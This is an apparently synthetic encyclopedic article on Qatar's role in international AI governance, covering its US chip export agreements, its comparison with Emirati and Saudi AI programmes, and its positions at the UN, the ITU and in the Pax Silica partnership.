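# Qatar in international AI governance and Gulf AI diplomacy

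## Qatar's place beside the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Qatar is a small monarchy on the Persian Gulf, with about three million inhabitants and some of the largest natural gas reserves in the world. Its ministers argue at the United Nations for AI rules that give every country and culture a voice, and they negotiate in Washington for the American chips that Qatar's AI programme depends on. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, its larger neighbours, want the same chips and have announced much bigger programmes.

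Gas pays for most of this. Qatar shares its main gas field with Iran and exports the output as liquefied natural gas, by tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Part of the income goes to its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). For defence Qatar relies on the United States, whose largest base in the Middle East, Al Udeid, lies outside Doha. American protection did not prevent two attacks in 2025. Iran fired missiles at the base in June, and Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha in September. President Trump then signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security.

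Qatar also acts as a mediator. It hosted the talks behind the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban, and it carried proposals between Israel and Hamas. A state that both sides of a conflict need is harder to ignore or bully, which mattered to Qatar because its neighbours had already tried to isolate it. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations, closed Qatar's only land border and shut their airspace and ports to it. They accused it of backing Islamist movements and being close to Iran, and their thirteen demands included closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Qatar refused, rerouted its imports, and waited until the four lifted the blockade in January 2021. The blockade gave Qatar a motive to own its infrastructure and to avoid another open quarrel with richer neighbours.

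No single ministry runs Qatar's AI diplomacy. Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, who is both prime minister and foreign minister, handles the political relationship with Washington. He met Secretary of State Marco Rubio there on 23 November 2026, as the two countries concluded texts on AI and minerals that, according to Libnanews' *Qatar et États-Unis signent sur les minerais et l’IA* (2026), came with no funded project. The trade minister, Ahmed bin Mohammed Al Sayed, signed the AI text, according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), which cites the state news agency. The communications minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, speaks for Qatar on AI rules. In Geneva, he launched the Global Alliance for AI Ethics (GAAIE), an initiative of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Qatar Launches Global Alliance for AI Ethics at UN AI Governance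 Dialogue* describes GAAIE as an intended mediator. QIA holds the money and owns Qai, the national AI company. Neither the trade minister, who signs for chips, nor the communications minister, who speaks about fair access to AI, controls QIA.

### Chips, compute and export controls

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. Most of the Gulf deals concern Nvidia's Blackwell series, including the GB300. Compute is the processing capacity available for AI, and people measure it either in chips or in the electrical power of data centres. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that a gigawatt corresponds to roughly 500,000 chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 Blackwell chips with a 100-megawatt data centre, or nearly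 3 kilowatts per chip. Any figure in that range is adequate for rough comparisons.

Export controls are government rules on which goods and technologies may be sold abroad, to whom and on what conditions. American rules matter most here because the leading chips are American and China has had few to spare. China's first announced deployment of Huawei AI chips abroad, in Malaysia in May 2025, involved 3,000 chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. Under Biden-era rules, every sale of advanced chips to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia needed Washington's approval, which can come with conditions on security and on who uses the chips. The rules also change quickly. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a worldwide system of tiers for chip access. But in November 2026 it tightened restrictions on sales to third-party data centres in countries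 under arms embargoes and added licence requirements for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

### The Emirati and Saudi programmes

The Emirati programme centres on G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother. During Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which Just Security estimates could hold up to 2.5 million chips. Press reports said the Emirates could buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating on the campus. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* gives no number of chips, but it records an Emirati promise to build or finance data centres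 in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to stop American technology from leaking to third parties.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* of November 2025 authorized G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. By early July 2026, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42, according to Just Security.

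Washington largely removed this obstacle on 10 July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that it would move the Emirates into Country Group A:5, a favoured category that includes long-standing American allies, and let the Emirati government and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The Bureau cited Emirati support in the war with Iran. Just Security argued that Washington had given up its licence-based limits on remote Chinese access to Emirati data centres and obtained little visible in return.

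The November 2026 agreement with the United States allows Qatar up to 300,000 chips through 2028. iFynx compares that ceiling with the 35,000 of a year earlier and gets a ratio of more than eight to one. The arithmetic is right, but the Emirates had by then been buying under different rules for four months, which matters for any comparison with Qatar.

Saudi Arabia has had no such upgrade. Humain, owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, started in May 2025 with a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips and the prospect of about 1 gigawatt of compute. In November 2025 Riyadh and Washington signed a "strategic artificial intelligence partnership", and Humain spoke of deploying up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The American approval that month covered about 6 per cent of that number. For the period since then, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk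 as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) lists only agreements between companies for the kingdom. The latest, from October 2026, is for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. Fifty of those megawatts are for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

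Saudi Arabia's Humain received at least some Nvidia Blackwell chips in December 2025, and TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, are live and serving customers. Still, 27,000 is a better guide than 600,000 to what Humain can do soon.

### What the Iran war did to Gulf data centres

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The company's cloud services in the region were still unreliable in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. In April Iran's armed forces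 published a video naming Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a possible target. Missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Neither Reuters nor Just Security lists a damaged data centre in Qatar, but the American base at Al Udeid exposes the country to the same danger.

Six people told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the 5-gigawatt project, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls, and chambers inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, would go ahead with added protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned while the specifics remained under "continuous review", which does not rule out the changes Reuters described.

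The war also damages the economic case for building data centres in the Gulf. Just Security's contributors estimate that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre before the war took about 22 months in the Emirates, compared with two years in the United States. To model the war's effects, they assume a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year. On those assumptions, which they call relatively conservative, returns in the Emirates probably fall below those in the United States.

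Companies have sounded calmer. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that a forum in June heard that major firms "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Ruth Berry of Nvidia offered the same reassurance in October, as Combs (2026) reported in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*. But Nvidia sells chips, so its plans can stay the same even if its customers move their data centres. There is also less to change than the announcements suggest. Nine days later, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the region's pipeline as "still almost entirely at the design stage".

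Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and soon returned, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Before Huang returned, Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf contracts rested on agreements between governments and would continue without him. Hancock saw a more immediate worry for Gulf governments in Congress, where the turmoil at Nvidia had given members new arguments for tighter chip controls.

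### Latecomer, specialist or hedger

One explanation observers give for Qatar's position is that it started late. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes Qai's launch as "following the example set by the UAE and Saudi Arabia", and iFynx, a software firm with clients in all three countries, says Qatar has far fewer data centres than either neighbour.

Others, especially in the Doha press, see Qatar as deliberately specializing. Alagos (2026), in *Qatar seen as testbed for applied AI deployment*, presents Qatar as a country that can lead by using AI across its economy. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) includes the argument that making AI understand the communities it serves is now harder than buying the latest technology. Fanar, an Arabic-language model from Hamad Bin Khalifa University, is the obvious example of this specialization.

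The view of Qatar as a hedger comes from the study of its foreign policy. Mehran Kamrava, a political scientist at Georgetown University in Qatar, argued in *Qatar: Small State, Big Politics* (2013) that the country habitually maintains working relations with rivals at the same time. Kamrava was not writing about AI, but applied to it, his argument would mean keeping options open between Washington and Beijing and staying out of a race with Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

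The table separates what each country has announced from what Washington allows and what exists.

| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI company | G42, 2018 | Humain, May 2025 | Qai, December 2025 |
| Largest announced plan | 5 GW campus | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years | No domestic campus on that scale |
| American permission | Licence-free for approved companies since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
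| Capacity in a specific project | 200 MW, due in 2026 | Up to 84 MW, in phases from late 2026 | 3.6 MW in one contract |
| Hardware | "First batch" of GB300 chips by July 2026 | Some Blackwell chips; AMD systems live | Deployment under way in October 2026 |

The 3.6 megawatts listed for Qatar come from one contract, worth 444 million riyals (about $122 million), that the Doha data-centre operator MEEZA signed to serve global cloud and AI workloads, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*. That capacity would support fewer than 2,000 Blackwell chips, though a single contract is weak evidence of the national total. Qai was also installing AI hardware with MEEZA in October 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026).

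Qatar was late to set up an AI company and buy computing hardware, but Qai appeared only seven months after Saudi Arabia's Humain. Qatar had already published a national AI strategy in 2019, a year before Saudi Arabia did.

Electricity supply partly supports the view that Qatar is pursuing a specialist niche. In 2023 Qatar generated roughly 55 terawatt-hours, the Emirates about 165 and Saudi Arabia more than 400. One gigawatt of data centres running continuously uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, which is a sixth of Qatar's output and about a twentieth of the Emirates'. A campus as large as the full Abu Dhabi one would use about four fifths of Qatar's output. Qatar has the gas to run new power stations but would have to build them first, so concentrating on services makes sense for now. Arabic is a weaker basis for a niche, because the Emirati model Jais came out in 2023, before Qatar's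 Fanar, and Saudi Arabia has its own model, ALLaM. Qatar's negotiations for 300,000 chips also suggest that its government wants more than a niche.

The view that Qatar is hedging is weakest on the choice between the United States and China, where it is easiest to test. Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains, in January 2026. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds chip race* (2026) groups it with the Emirates and Israel, which had bombed Doha in September 2025, in cooperation meant to blunt China's technological edge. The agenda in Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026) puts advanced technology in one package with defence and investment, so turning to Chinese suppliers could put much more than chips at risk. Hedging between the Emirates and Saudi Arabia is harder to rule out, because it can be hard to tell from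 outside whether a country is avoiding a race or losing it. Any hedging by Qatar would hardly be unusual in the Gulf. Just Security interprets Emirati and Saudi investments in French AI and quantum companies as a way to keep options outside both the American and Chinese camps.

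## What Qatar argues at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums

Qatar has much less compute than its neighbours, but it has one vote in the UN General Assembly, like every other member. In September 2024, the Assembly's members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to start a dialogue on AI governance and set up a scientific panel. The Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325.

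The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy. Their report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, universities and civil society. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and neither body covers military AI. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next, in New York in May 2027.

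The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so there is no record of how individual states would have voted. But when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States one of the two against. By supporting the Dialogue, Qatar differs slightly from the United States, which it asks for chips, but this does Qatar little harm while the Dialogue cannot restrict anyone.

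### The minister's speech in Geneva

Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, the communications minister, spoke in a high-level session of the Dialogue. Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Announces Launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics* quotes him committing Qatar to "a global consensus that ensures artificial intelligence is safe, trustworthy, and responsible" and benefits all countries. In the agency's paraphrase, he named three priorities: closing gaps in compute, data and talent; making different countries' AI rules interoperable; and keeping human rights and human oversight at the centre.

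All three were already on the United Nations' agenda for the Dialogue, which includes compute and skills for developing countries, compatible approaches to governance, human rights, and human oversight. Keeping to the agenda is normal at a first session, but the speech therefore gives little idea of what Qatar would insist on when governments disagree.

Al Mannai argued that AI should serve sustainable development and that the world should close the gap in compute. Qatar's own shortage is unusual because it can pay for advanced chips but needs American permission to import them, whereas many other countries cannot afford them. Neither of the news agency's two reports on the speech includes an offer of compute or money to those countries.

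Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE*, an analysis from two days later, adds that Al Mannai wanted an international framework for cooperation among governments, universities, companies and international organizations. It also attributes to him the principles of justice, transparency and accountability. Almost no government rejects these principles, but governments disagree about what a company must disclose, to whom, and what happens if it refuses. The agency reports no comments from the minister on those questions.

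Interoperability is more concrete. Countries would keep their own AI rules but make them compatible, so that a company could show compliance in several countries without starting again in each one. That would suit Qatar, which wants its data centres to serve foreign customers.

The news agency's analysis also contains much more specific proposals, but they come from Mohammed Saeed Al Saqtri, a technology and cybersecurity expert, not the government. He wants states to require companies to assess risks before launching a system and to disclose what kind of data they trained it on. He also wants human oversight of high-risk uses and an international mechanism for mutual recognition, under which one country would accept another's finding that a system meets the standard. His model is civil aviation. Readers could easily mistake these proposals for Qatari policy because a state agency published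 them in an article about a Qatari initiative, but only human oversight and interoperability are also among the minister's priorities.

Qatar's National Human Rights Committee, an official body that does not speak for the foreign ministry, has also gone further than the minister. At its conference in Doha in May 2025, its chairperson, Maryam bint Abdullah Al Attiyah, called for oversight, accountability and remedies for every violation that results from AI, according to UNDP's *Doha hosted groundbreaking international conference on artificial intelligence and human rights*. This demands more than transparency, because a remedy requires someone whom the victim can hold responsible. The conference adopted a set of recommendations called the Doha Declaration (Ataullah, 2025, *Doha Declaration calls for integrating human rights principles into every stage*). In February 2026 the committee was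 still calling for the declaration to be implemented, according to The Peninsula.

### The Global Alliance for AI Ethics

Mohammed Ghaly, who directs the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, co-chairs the GAAIE alliance. In Qatar News Agency's *HBKU*, he complains that the debate on AI ethics has been a "Western-centric echo" that leaves out other civilizations. GAAIE's stated aim is to bring diverse ethical traditions into the technical and regulatory frameworks for AI. That could mean, for example, testing medical chatbots on end-of-life questions that Muslim, Catholic and secular doctors would answer differently.

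The university has announced two main projects, both of which were still plans at the launch. A Global AI Ethics Observatory would independently audit AI systems, score them on ethics and compare them. A Global Heritage AI Project would coordinate the digitization of neglected archives and of material in languages with little digital text, which the university says include Arabic. The launch announcement invites universities, civil society groups and policymakers to join, but it gives no budget or list of member organizations, so in July 2026 GAAIE consisted mostly of the university, a board and a programme of work.

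The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supported a roundtable at GAAIE's launch, where the board and experts nominated by the UN worked on a plan for collaboration. This support for a side event does not make GAAIE a UN body or show that other governments endorse it.

Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches Global Alliance for AI Ethics at UN* describes having a university as the sponsor instead of a ministry as an advantage, because companies and campaigners may talk more freely. But the university has close ties to the state. It is part of Qatar Foundation, whose chairperson is Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, the emir's mother. She told the 2026 Web Summit in Doha that technology should be "guided by values, not operating beyond them", according to *HH Sheikha Moza bint Nasser delivers opening remarks on the first day* by Qatar's Government Communications Office. GAAIE's aim goes back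 to a conference the university held in September 2025, which ended with a call for a culturally inclusive AI framework, according to a university press release on SpaceDaily. The conference's strategic partner was the communications ministry, and its sponsors included the health ministry and Barzan Holdings, a state defence company, according to Sheikha Moza bint Nasser's website.

The observatory would face a sharper conflict of interest because the same university developed Fanar, the Arabic-language model. An honest comparison of AI systems would require the university to evaluate its own product. Publishing an audit critical of Fanar would make GAAIE much more credible.

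### Votes, group statements and summit declarations

The General Assembly often avoids votes on AI, although votes should be a better guide to a government's position than launches. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on non-military AI without a vote: an American-led one in March on safe and trustworthy systems, and a Chinese-led one in July on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 120 states co-sponsored the first and more than 140 the second, and the United States and China supported each other's texts. Co-sponsorship therefore also reveals little about which approach a government prefers.

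Autonomous weapons have divided states more clearly. In November 2023 the Assembly's committee on disarmament passed its first resolution on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views but did not ban any weapons. Qatar's neighbours Saudi Arabia and the Emirates abstained. Qatar did not abstain or vote against, so it either voted in favour or missed the vote.

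Other countries often speak for Qatar, which belongs to the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and to the Arab League. When members of the scientific panel briefed governments before the Geneva session, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, and Saudi Arabia spoke for the Arab League, according to the UAE Mission to the UN. Such joint statements contain only what all the members can accept, so they are less informative about a single country's priorities than its own interventions. The UAE, for example, endorsed both statements and then added its own questions about disabled people, AI in humanitarian work, and the energy and water that data centres use.

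In February 2025, France published a list of about sixty signatories to the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The list included the United Arab Emirates but not Qatar. This is odd for a government that argues for inclusive AI, but the declaration was voluntary, so one missing signature is weak evidence of Qatar's position. Whether Qatar endorsed the declaration of the India summit in February 2026 matters less, because that text was also voluntary and was broad enough for both the United States and China to accept.

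### The telecommunication conference in Doha

Qatar's largest success as a convener in 2026 came at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and sets telecommunication standards. Its members hold a plenipotentiary conference every four years to elect the agency's leadership and set its programme. The ITU had scheduled the 2026 conference for Doha, from 9 to 27 November (ITU, 2025).

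The war with Iran nearly moved the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference out of Doha. In August the ITU Council held an extraordinary session on whether the city was safe, according to *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026), from the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications administrations. The ITU's staff judged Qatar stable enough for international events but warned of lower attendance and transport problems. The alternative was Geneva in January 2027, which would cost an additional 1.51 million Swiss francs. Qatar presented its own risk analysis, and its ambassador in Geneva, Hend Al Muftah, told the Council that preparations were at full pace, according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Confirms It Is Ready to Host ITU Plenipotentiary Conference* (2026). The African and Arab Groups wrote in support, as did Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Uzbekistan. A majority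 of the Council spoke in support of Doha, and the Council kept Geneva as a fallback.

The conference opened on schedule. ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin told delegates that new technologies were developing faster than institutions could adapt, according to 汪 (2026) in *国际电联秘书长呼吁共建普惠性数字未来*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency. By the close, 179 of the 194 member states had taken part and 158 had signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal texts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

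On AI, delegates agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build skills, according to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) calls this an expansion of the ITU's AI work. The agreement continues the agency's work under a 2022 resolution, since ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) organizes that work under solutions, skills and standards. The ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorized users, so outsiders have only its summary.

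Interoperability and skills were also among Al Mannai's priorities in Geneva, but they are among the least controversial ideas in AI governance, so the overlap does not show that Qatar got them included. Governments disagreed more over how far the ITU should be involved in running the internet. CircleID notes that the closing announcement does not explain how they settled this. Ahmad AlMuslemani, the Qatari regulator who chaired the conference, spoke at the end about consensus and turning decisions into results. A chair is expected to stay neutral, so hosting may have made it harder for Qatar to push its own positions.

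Doha hosts regional meetings as well. Lamari (2026), in *Doha forum charts course for Arab AI, digital policy*, reported on one in September.

### The charter for AI in humanitarian work

On 5 December 2026, Maryam bint Ali bin Nasser Al Misnad, the minister of state for international cooperation, launched an ethical charter for AI in humanitarian work at the Doha Forum, an annual diplomatic conference. The charter sets minimum ethical and operational standards for any such use of AI in Qatar, according to Al Arab's *وزير الدولة للتعاون الدولي تدشن الميثاق الأخلاقي لاستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Its seven principles cover the data of people who receive aid and oversight of how agencies use the technology.

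Al Misnad's reasoning was more concrete than most Qatari statements on AI ethics. AI can help agencies predict crises, estimate needs and deliver aid faster. It can also make mistakes, show bias or reveal data that puts people in danger, and the refugees, children and disabled people it harms are the least able to object. If an AI system wrongly removes a family from a food list, the family can seldom appeal or go to another supplier.

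Al Arab names the United Kingdom, Qatar University and several national and UN institutions as partners in launching the ethical charter, which does not mean they signed it. The charter has no legal force of its own and is meant to operate alongside existing laws and the powers of existing institutions.

Still, the charter could more plausibly change practice than GAAIE could. It appears to come from a working group led by Qatar's foreign ministry and the Qatar Fund for Development, the state's aid agency, in partnership with the British foreign ministry. Qatar University's *Artificial Intelligence in Humanitarian Settings* lists contributors to the wider project, including Qatar Charity, the Qatar Red Crescent, the World Health Organization and the UN's humanitarian office. Several of these organizations would have to apply the standards. If the Fund made compliance a condition of its grants,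 the voluntary charter would become nearly compulsory for organizations that need the money.

### Whether convening changes who writes the rules

The best case for Qatar's approach is that people who help draft voluntary texts can influence what later becomes obligatory. UNESCO's members adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and Al Saqtri points out that many countries have since consulted it when drafting laws. ITU standards are also voluntary until a regulator or a large buyer requires them. Countries without an AI industry often lack the staff and money to take part in early drafting. A rich state that is used to mediating, such as Qatar, can pay for the meetings and get most sides to attend.

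Sceptics can also cite the UNESCO example. Qatar and the other members had agreed on that text almost five years before GAAIE's launch, and diversity was already among its values, so it is not obvious what another voluntary initiative adds. Reputation is also a declared aim. Al Muftah called the Geneva launch an ideal platform "to showcase Qatar's capacity for strategic, values-led technological leadership."

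The sceptics have the stronger case on GAAIE so far. The organisers of an initiative meant to widen participation should be able to name the participants, and the launch announcement did not identify them. Qatar's motive matters less than the sceptics suggest, because a government that wants a good reputation may pay for useful work to get it. Supporters have better evidence in the ITU conference, which brought 179 countries to a region at war, but those countries would have had seats in Geneva too. To show that Qatar widens who writes the rules, supporters would need an example of a standard or clause that turned out differently because of people Qatar brought in.

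### Frontier models and binding rules

Qatar has been least specific about frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Al Mannai said in Geneva that AI should be safe and human oversight meaningful. The agency's reports contain nothing from him about testing models before release, reporting incidents, limiting dangerous capabilities, or a treaty. Qatar was not among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023, although Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were. The declaration was signed at an invitation-only summit, so Qatar's absence was not necessarily a refusal.

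Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, and governments and technology leaders agreed on the need for testing and oversight but not on who should set the rules, according to Arete News. The UN's trade and development agency called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times.

In its public statements, Qatar leans away from binding global rules but does not rule them out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the Geneva session by calling for coordinated global rules to limit AI's risks. Al Mannai asked for interoperability, which would leave each country's rules in place. Hamad Bin Khalifa University wants GAAIE to move the ethics debate from a "prohibition-focused model" to one that enables innovation.

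Qatar also has a practical reason to stay vague. Binding rules on frontier models would fall mainly on American companies. The US government opposes giving the UN a role in setting such rules, and it decides how many chips Qatar may buy. Other governments have had little reason to press Qatar for a clearer position because it does not build frontier models. They will have more reason if it acquires enough chips to train them or to host companies that do.

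## The technology agreements with the United States, May 2025 to November 2026

The first big package of agreements between the United States and Qatar under President Trump did not include chips. Trump visited Doha on 14 and 15 May 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $1.2 Trillion Economic Commitment in Qatar* (2025) announced an "economic exchange" of at least $1.2 trillion and deals from the visit worth more than $243.5 billion.

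### What the Doha visit produced

| Item | Billions of dollars | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Parsons | Up to 97 | 30 engineering projects the company had won |
| Boeing and GE Aerospace | 96 | Qatar Airways order for up to 210 aircraft |
| McDermott | 8.5 | Seven active energy projects |
| General Atomics | Nearly 2 | Military drones |
| Raytheon | 1 | Defences against drones |
| Quantinuum | Up to 1 | Quantum computing venture |
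| **Subtotal** | **205.5** | |
| Statement of intent on defence | Over 38 | Potential investments |
| **Total** | **243.5** | |

The White House introduced these items as "just a few" of the deals, but they add up to exactly the announced total, so the total presumably includes nothing else. The items include $38 billion for defence that neither government had promised to spend, and without it they fall short of the total. Eighteen months later, according to Gulf Times, the two sides were still reviewing progress under that statement of intent and discussing "potential investments".

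The $1.2 trillion figure is less credible. It is more than five times Qatar's annual GDP. Trade between the two countries was $5.64 billion in 2024, and at that rate it would take over two hundred years to reach $1.2 trillion. The White House gave no breakdown of the figure and no deadline more specific than "the coming decade and beyond".

Quantinuum's venture is the only advanced computing project on the list and accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the total. The company, formed in 2021 from Honeywell's quantum business and the British firm Cambridge Quantum, builds computers that use the quantum states of single atoms to work on problems ordinary computers handle badly. They are no substitute for AI chips. Through the venture with Al Rabban Capital, a Qatari company, Qatar is to invest up to $1 billion in technology and training. When the two governments listed their technology cooperation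 in November 2026, the summary in Gulf Times did not mention quantum computing, but this is weak evidence about the venture because it is between companies, not governments.

Qatar's own account of the visit, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar, US Strengthen Strategic Relations during President Trump's Visit to Doha* (2025), has no dollar figures but more about technology. It lists letters of intent with Dell and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, and a memorandum of understanding with IBM. The Qatari party to all three was the interior ministry, and the foreign ministry listed them under law enforcement. They look like early steps towards buying systems for the police and other interior ministry services.

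More important for what followed, the two countries also "agreed to explore alignment on export control mechanisms for critical technologies" in the same statement. Alignment would mean that Qatar checks buyers, users and re-exports of sensitive goods by standards close to the American ones. This would make Qatar a safer destination for chips and give its officials an argument to use when they ask Washington for them. The Emirates were much further along in May 2025. They already had an "AI Acceleration Partnership" with the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Qatar got an agreement of that name a year and a half later.

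### What Pax Silica asks of its members

In between, Qatar joined Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to organize friendly countries around the AI supply chain. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) describes that chain as running from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and AI infrastructure. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the declaration on 12 December, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

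Signatories of the Pax Silica declaration affirm that they intend to invest together and to build trusted networks, data centres and AI models. They also affirm that they will protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure from "undue access or control by countries of concern", according to the summary in Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The declaration is not binding (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But Washington could withhold chips from a member that ignored it, which gives the promise about countries of concern more weight than the others.

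Five days after the first signatures, the Qatari prime minister met Rubio in Washington for the two countries' seventh strategic dialogue, according to the *Joint Statement on the Seventh Qatar-United States Strategic Dialogue* (2025) from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Al Sayed, the trade minister, signed Pax Silica on 12 January 2026. *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, says Qatar signed because it wants to become a regional and international hub for AI, diversify its economy, and find partners in semiconductors, advanced computing and cybersecurity. Al Sayed also mentioned American supply chains and business for American companies in the region, according to GCC Business News' *Qatar, US sign Pax Silica Declaration to boost tech cooperation*.

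The United States wanted investment and materials from Qatar. In a statement quoted by Harici, a Turkish outlet, the State Department called Qatar an "indispensable partner" because of its investment in energy, technology and minerals. Before the war with Iran, Qatar also produced about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need for cooling.

Qatar signed two further texts in 2026. In June Al Sayed signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity in Washington, an annex to the declaration, according to Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Minister of State for Foreign Trade Affairs Participates in Pax Silica Summit* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as committing its signatories to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. On 15 November Qatar, the Emirates and Israel were among nine partners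 that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. It sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and proposes five working groups, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). This understanding is close to the alignment on export controls that Doha and Washington had agreed to explore in 2025.

Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a Washington think tank, supports Pax Silica but found few tangible results after the June summit. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, he warned that the project would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits. Chips for Qatar would be such a benefit, but membership does not explain them well. Washington had authorized chips for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, before the Emirates joined, while Qatar waited ten months after joining for its own.

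### The SI partnership

Qatar and the United States signed the agreement on Monday 23 November 2026, during the eighth strategic dialogue. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) carries that date, and Gulf Times' *Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs, US Secretary of State Chair* (2026) puts the dialogue on the same day. Later dates are in circulation because The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) and other press reports came out on 25 November.

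Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qai and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Qai's allocation is a third of the total, a larger share than the fifth that, according to press reports, G42 was to receive under the 2025 Emirati plan.

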